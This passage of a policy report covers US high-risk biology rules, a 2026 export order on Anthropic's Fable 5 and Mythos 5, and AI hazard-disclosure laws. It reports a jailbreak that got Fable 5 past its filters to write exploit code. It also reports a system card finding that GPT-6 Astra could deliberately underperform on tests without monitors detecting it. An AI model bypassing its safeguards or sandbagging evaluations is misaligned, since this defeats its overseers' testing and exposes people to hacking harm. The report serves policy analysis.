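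Regulators could instead define controlled agents by their genetic sequences. Companies that make DNA to order already compare customers' requests with sequences from dangerous organisms. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that sequences could help determine whether an organism belonged to a listed species, but that scientists couldn't reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an unfamiliar organism would be dangerous. Prediction has improved a great deal since then, but software that predicts what a sequence does may also help someone design a harmful one that doesn't resemble any of the sequences those companies check against.

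A third approach is to ask what an organism or an experiment on it could do. American policy on federally funded research has moved this way. A 2012 policy covered 15 named agents and toxins, and applied when research on them might have one of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment. Its replacement in May 2024 covered many more agents and added a category, defined by the pathogens' properties, for those that might cause a pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a pathogen more harmful, while the White House wrote stricter rules.

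Those rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved in July. The policy calls its method "risk-based" rather than "list-based". It keeps much the same seven outcomes as the 2012 policy but drops the list of agents, so the outcomes apply to research on any biological agent. The government won't fund work that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. If an outcome is only a possibility, a new independent board must review the project before it can get funding.

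Dropping the list makes the rules harder to apply. Researchers must decide whether their work has the "potential" for a listed outcome, and the policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider more than trivial. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

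The projects suspended so far lend some support to these worries. The government halted 40 projects in 2025, according to Huxiu, and about half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology also objected that the new categories are broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. The society would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

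Detailed guidance could remove some of the uncertainty, but the policy sets two different deadlines for it. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, which ends in January 2027. The suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review board are in place.

The policy includes a check that would have been useful at Dugway. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work could be dangerous, and the review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they say it couldn't be. A deliberately false statement can make a scientist or institution ineligible for federal research funding for up to five years.

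The ban mostly doesn't cover work done entirely on a computer, even designing a new pathogen. The restrictions begin when a researcher proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to watch developments where biology and AI meet.

The new policy governs what the government funds and does not change the select-agent or export rules. A newly engineered pathogen could therefore be too dangerous for the government to fund, but an American laboratory could still send it to another without a Form 2 if it matched nothing on the select-agent list.

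## When does foreign use of an AI model count as an export?

A foreign customer who uses an AI model over the internet gets its answers but not the model itself. It is unclear under US export law whether this counts as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated it as one and told Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its models. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

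The department wasn't enforcing any control-list entry that covered the models. Instead, it imposed the requirement through a private letter to the company.

### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations govern exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, largely through the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code that shows what kind of item it covers. In 4E091, the entry for AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter finds the entry that fits an item, then checks whether sending it to a particular country requires a licence and whether an exception applies.

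The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. For example, a machine tool is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and the instructions for building the tool are technology.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague has exported it to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The Energy Department's Part 810 rules treat foreign employees in American offices similarly.

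BIS can also tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for something the published rules would let it export freely. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters about products for China as recently as 2025. The U.S. Code (2023) expressly allows individual notices about services that could support foreign missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Just Security, the government keeps its letters private, and they often come before a public rule. Secrecy can help stop a risky shipment without alerting the buyer, but it also leaves the company's customers and competitors unsure what the government has prohibited.

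### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS created entry 4E091 in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of AI chips. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Performing that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

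A developer can estimate this number fairly easily, but it measures the work that went into a model rather than what the model can do. Price thresholds for arms sales have much the same weakness. A developer with a better training method could make an equally hazardous model that fell below the threshold.

The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- **Close allies.** Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, could generally hold the weights in any of those countries without a licence.
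- **Most other countries**, among them India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Companies from the first group could store weights there if they met conditions on physical and computer security. Local companies needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.
- **Macau and countries under a US arms embargo**, such as China and Russia. Exporters could not expect a licence to send weights there.

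The storage conditions resembled the select-agent rules on barriers and alarms, in that an inspector could check whether a data centre met them.

The entry exempted open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can practically contain published weights. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because withholding a model protects little if anyone can download a better one. Oddly, the exemption for published weights let a developer release its weights to the whole world without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to a single company in India.

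A customer in India could also keep using the same model over the internet, because the entry covered only the weights.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". But the administration seems to have stopped enforcing the rule without removing its text. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a related worldwide licence requirement for AI chips as still in the regulations but no longer enforced for most countries. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked in August 2026, still mentions country-specific limits on computing power. Reddie also describes 4E091 as unenforced.

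### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with filters that blocked many requests related to hacking.

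On Friday the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that until further notice the company had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", a term that excludes American citizens and permanent residents. Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick warned that non-compliance would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

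Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

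The second provision fits the order poorly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered everyone who wasn't an American citizen or permanent resident. A Canadian lawyer needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Even if officials were worried that an adversary could use an account in Canada, that wouldn't explain why the order left Americans free to use the models, since an adversary could use an American's account too.

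Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he feared use by foreign military intelligence. Both could be right, because he made the finding that the regulation calls for but apparently gave no facts to support it.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models for everyone that evening. It had no reliable way to verify its users' nationalities in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Employers can comply with the deemed-export rule because they generally know who their staff are, but a company with a public chatbot usually has little more than a user's email address and payment card. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic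 later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality.

### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick partly reversed the order in a letter dated 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could now have the model. Foreign governments and companies still couldn't, and officials in Europe and other allied countries complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

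The annex worked a little like the Energy Department's general list for nuclear know-how, but it approved organisations instead of countries. Lutnick could change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

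The letter of 26 June gave no relief for Fable 5, although that model had more safeguards. This may be consistent, because the government could vet about 100 institutions and trust them with a more dangerous model, whereas the protection for Fable 5 depended almost entirely on its filters.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

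Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes a new filter that blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised to let government testers try both the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

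Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm was not neutral, since it represented a company that sued over the order, but its objection is a good one. An inspector could check whether Reagan's promise about foreign mechanics on the Saudi AWACS aircraft was kept, but it is much harder to judge when a company has stopped working "diligently" with the government.

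### Competing accounts of the cause

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a body of code and fix the flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak that unlocked the more powerful model's full hacking abilities. Officials considered this very serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

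Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It tested other models, and several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All of them could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's comparison is the most specific public evidence on either side. It is good evidence that the demonstration gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do with other code, because a weak model may find the same easy flaws as a strong one but miss the hard ones. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. It says that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

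The two sides also disagree about whether the company cooperated. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another official told Politico that "export controls were a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call it was asked to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but given no details. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

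The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This might explain why the order was temporary, but not why it applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could attack the same systems.

#### The South Korean company

Another explanation concerns who had received Mythos. According to the Washington Post, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the administration had approved access for 111 organisations, but Anthropic then gave access to about 50 more and took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

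Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* adds that the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately, days before the export order. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. It earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, but its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, also received access to Mythos.

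The claim rests on anonymous sources, and it can't fully explain the worldwide order. SK Telecom had already lost access, so officials didn't need the order to protect Mythos from the company. The dispute may still have made them less willing to trust Anthropic when Amazon's report arrived. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes Wired's more cautious account, in which the two concerns "appear to have compounded".

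If the Post's account is right, the dispute was partly about the recipient's name, a basic part of any sensitivity disclosure. A fixed rule on when Anthropic had to name new recipients and how long officials had to object would have been much simpler than a worldwide ban.

### Weights, answers and access

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face but less convincing the further the order extends beyond the weights.

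Weights fit the export rules best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. It could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The letter of 26 June removed this problem for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

A model's answer might also be technology in the legal sense. For example, a foreign user might get Fable 5 to write a working method of attack, and somebody might need this information to develop or use hacking software that the regulations control. It wouldn't matter that the model stayed on Anthropic's servers, because the user would have received the information. But this reasoning wouldn't cover most answers, such as a summary of a contract. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's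 filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which depends on disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another objection to this theory. Lutnick restricted the two models by name, without mentioning particular answers or any controlled item they would help someone make. The answers also didn't exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading of the order, in which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive capabilities and wasn't claiming authority over AI models in general.

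#### Is hosted access a service?

The broadest theory, that any foreign use of the model is an export, conflicts with the department's earlier guidance. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company doesn't export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as it transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

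Rozenshtein points out that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power, so its passage in the House is decent evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

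Under the regulations, a deemed export also requires a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the technology behind the item. A Fable 5 user types a question and reads the reply, without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. The Harvard essay therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

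Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's account of both sides, presents the argument for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that an advanced AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A rule that ignored hosted access would also have strange results, because a foreign intelligence service would need a licence to receive a model's weights but not to rent access to the same hacking ability.

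#### Distillation and object code

The Harvard essay predicts that the government would defend the order by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model may acquire many of the first one's skills without copying its weights. The government could argue that if foreigners can extract the technology this way, giving them access to the model amounts to releasing the technology.

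Anthropic would find it awkward to dispute this, because it has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have done that to its models.

The essay answers by comparing AI models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code, the unreadable version that it runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. On the essay's argument, the chance of distillation likewise shouldn't make hosted access a deemed export.

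The comparison with object code is a strong argument about foreigners in the United States. A person with object code has the whole program and can take it apart in private, whereas someone distilling a hosted model has to keep querying it, and the provider may notice and close the account. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends controlled object code to another country is still exporting it. For those users, the dispute is about whether Anthropic exports anything controlled when it sends an answer.

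Distillation also requires many answers. A few employees of a Canadian law firm could extract very little of Fable 5, but a network of accounts sending millions of questions might extract a lot, whatever nationality the account holders claimed. Limiting volume and checking for coordinated accounts would address distillation more directly than banning foreigners. Distillation also had little to do with the jailbreak, which raised concerns about what a single answer might contain.

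#### Other legal routes

BIS could have used a temporary control-list category called 0Y521, which Mayer Brown suggests for models that meet published technical criteria. Developers could then check whether their models qualified. The Treasury Department's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

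The interim-controls provision might give the department a basis for the order that depends less on foreign military intelligence. But section 4817 also sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying emerging technologies, and it is unclear whether the department could skip it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval.

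On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. Fable 5 was an important part of its product. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the models were informational materials. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the judge never ruled on whether hosted access is an export.

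### What the letter disclosed about the hazard

An "is informed" letter is an order rather than a sensitivity disclosure, but the one sent to Anthropic was the main document in which the government explained the danger to the company. It contained very little of what an overseer would want to know about a transfer.

| Question | What Lutnick wrote on 12 June | What he apparently left out |
|---|---|---|
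| What is changing hands? | The two models' names, and a ban on exporting or releasing them to any foreign person without a licence | Whether the danger came from the weights, the answers or all use |
| What could the wrong holder do with it? | A finding that the models might reach foreign military intelligence | The capability, the evidence, and whether other models had the same capability |
| How well will the recipient protect it? | Nothing specific | Any assessment of Anthropic's safeguards or its foreign users |
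| Why transfer it anyway? | Nothing specific | The models' value to companies and allies defending their computers |
| What happens if something changes? | The requirement would last until further notice, and Anthropic could apply for a licence | What would persuade the department to lift it |

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. A company can't easily fix a fault, or show that it doesn't exist, if it has to guess which fault the government means.

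Congress automatically receives the certification for a large arms sale, but four House members, two from each party, had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts to work out what the department had done in this case. They sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) and requested a reply by 26 June. They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, who had tested the models, whether open-weight models could do the same things, and what criteria the department would use to restore access. They also offered to hold a classified meeting, so secrecy was not a good reason to leave Congress uninformed.

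Kessler answered a few of these points in July. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, but he did not describe what CAISI had found. A written assessment by CAISI would be the nearest equivalent to an arms-sale annex on sensitivity.

Anthropic disclosed the order publicly on the evening of 12 June, and journalists who obtained copies over the next few days reported its wording. Lutnick himself announced the withdrawal on X on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Miller reported. He did not explain in the post what those risks had been or how they had changed.

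## What must AI developers already disclose about a model's hazards?

AI developers already publish far more about their models' hazards than Lutnick put in his letter to Anthropic. A system card, the report a developer issues on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, can run to hundreds of pages. The European Union and California require some disclosure, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. Since June 2026, the US government has invited developers to let it test their most advanced models before release.

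Developers write most of these documents for the release of a model to the general public, so they have no particular recipient to discuss. A notice about selling radars to Egypt, by contrast, has to discuss Egypt, at least briefly.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Anyone | Usually on release day | None of its own |
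| EU model report | The developer | The EU's AI Office, in confidence | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public, and a state agency for some reports | By release, then after serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The public and a new state office | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
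| US order of 2 June | Nobody has to write a report | Security agencies, in secret | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners | None in the order |

### System cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a single system card because they are one model with different safeguards, as were the versions released in June. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking, safeguards, the model's conduct as an agent, and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

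One exercise on biological risk tested how much the model helps people with difficult scientific work. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another of the company's models. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model, such as overestimating how new its ideas were.

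Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. An overseer wouldn't know either, because the card gives many measurements but no rule connecting them to the conclusion.

Autonomy tests cover, among other things, whether the model could do AI research by itself and so speed up the development of more capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but that it probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. According to METR (2026), the evaluation was unpaid and relied on hosted access and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved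 the final text. The observations dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release. METR had meanwhile published a fuller assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information.

That assessment estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) indicates that it had recently updated the threshold. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but a reader comparing two system cards needs to know whether the threshold changed between them.

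Anthropic's card of 1 September on the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, names hacking tests such as ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. It reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of how its models behave.

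OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is much more informative than the stock warning in an arms-sale annex, because it describes what someone could do with the model.

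The card reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that when OpenAI told the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. None of the three arms-sale notices compared earlier contains a similarly unfavorable admission about the weapon or the buyer.

OpenAI revised the card on three dates in September. On the 9th, it added that not observing misbehaviour in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who downloaded the original on 3 September would have missed this caveat, though the change log makes it easy to find.

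A system card normally comes out on the day of release, too late for an outsider to object before the transfer. OpenAI gave earlier warning about Astra in August, when it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In a later notice, OpenAI promised to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI gave these warnings voluntarily, and another developer could release a similar model without them.

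### The EU model report

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the unenforced American control on weights. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

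Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a "Safety and Security Model Report". It covers:

- the model's design, capabilities, versions and expected uses
- the developer's analysis of four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people
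- the safeguards, and the security measures protecting the weights
- reports by outside evaluators, where there are any
- the reasons for going ahead, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

The last item is better than anything in the arms-sale annex. It requires the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe its safety margins and state in advance which conditions would undermine its argument. An official at the AI Office can then watch for those conditions.

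The developer must deliver the report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. There is no waiting period between report and release, so the AI Office may receive the report on the day Europeans start using the model. The developer must also update the report regularly for its most capable models, and for any model when something materially undermines its reasons for release.

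On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer. The AI Office therefore has much more power than someone reading a system card, although it generally has to use that power after release.

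The report is confidential, and developers publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help someone steal the model or defeat its safeguards. But because the whole report is confidential, an American overseer can't rely on receiving it, even though many of these models have American developers.

The AI Office also represents the receiving side. In an arms sale, the State Department considers whether the foreign buyer can be trusted with the weapon. When an American company offers a model in Europe, the AI Office considers whether the model is safe for Europe, so it has little reason to ask on its form whether European users or governments can be trusted.

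### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law lets developers put all this in the model's system card, a document they first published voluntarily.

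The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of the model. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. Nuclear officials similarly consider whether a country could get comparable help from another supplier.

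Large developers must also publish a general framework describing how they manage these risks and secure unreleased weights. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their models.

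A developer normally has 15 days to tell the office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this provision wouldn't require a report if foreign spies copied the weights and hurt nobody. That is a serious omission for an overseer worried about transfers, because the most damaging theft might well be one that hasn't injured anyone yet.

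New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, adopts most of California's approach. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator where large developers must file a statement identifying their owners. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed amendments with legislators before signing the act in December 2025, and the state dropped this ban.

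Neither law lets officials approve or block a release. The state attorneys general can seek penalties when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. The fines are small for companies of this size, but a court case over a false safety claim would also be embarrassing. Congress may override some of these rules. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

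### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that offered developers a voluntary review. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen the country's cybersecurity and keep its lead in AI. According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models.

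The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to create a framework that would let a developer ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text of the order in the Federal Register, states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

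Under the order, the government receives the model for testing but no document describing it. Testing could be much more useful than a developer's own account, since the NSA can try attacks the developer never thought of and compare the results with what it knows about foreign hackers. But officials have no written claims they can later hold the developer to, and the order doesn't require them to report their own findings to Congress in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participants may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and attempts to break its safeguards.

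The order refers to release to "other trusted partners", although many accounts describe the access as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define these partners, limit how long they can have the model to themselves, or provide for eventual public release. A developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to chosen partners indefinitely.

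An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it over concerns about stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The centre doubts that 30 days is long enough for officials and a developer to agree on what the tests show and fix the faults. It also questions whether the agencies are able to do the job. The administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the process. The order also doesn't say what happens if the testers miss the deadline.

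The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the tests could help a developer train a model to do well on them, or show an attacker what officials consider dangerous. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the deadlines, the method of choosing partners or a developer's right to contest a decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier voluntary agreements, which gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency either.

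### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After government officials saw its plans and the model's capabilities, they asked for a limited release, and OpenAI began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

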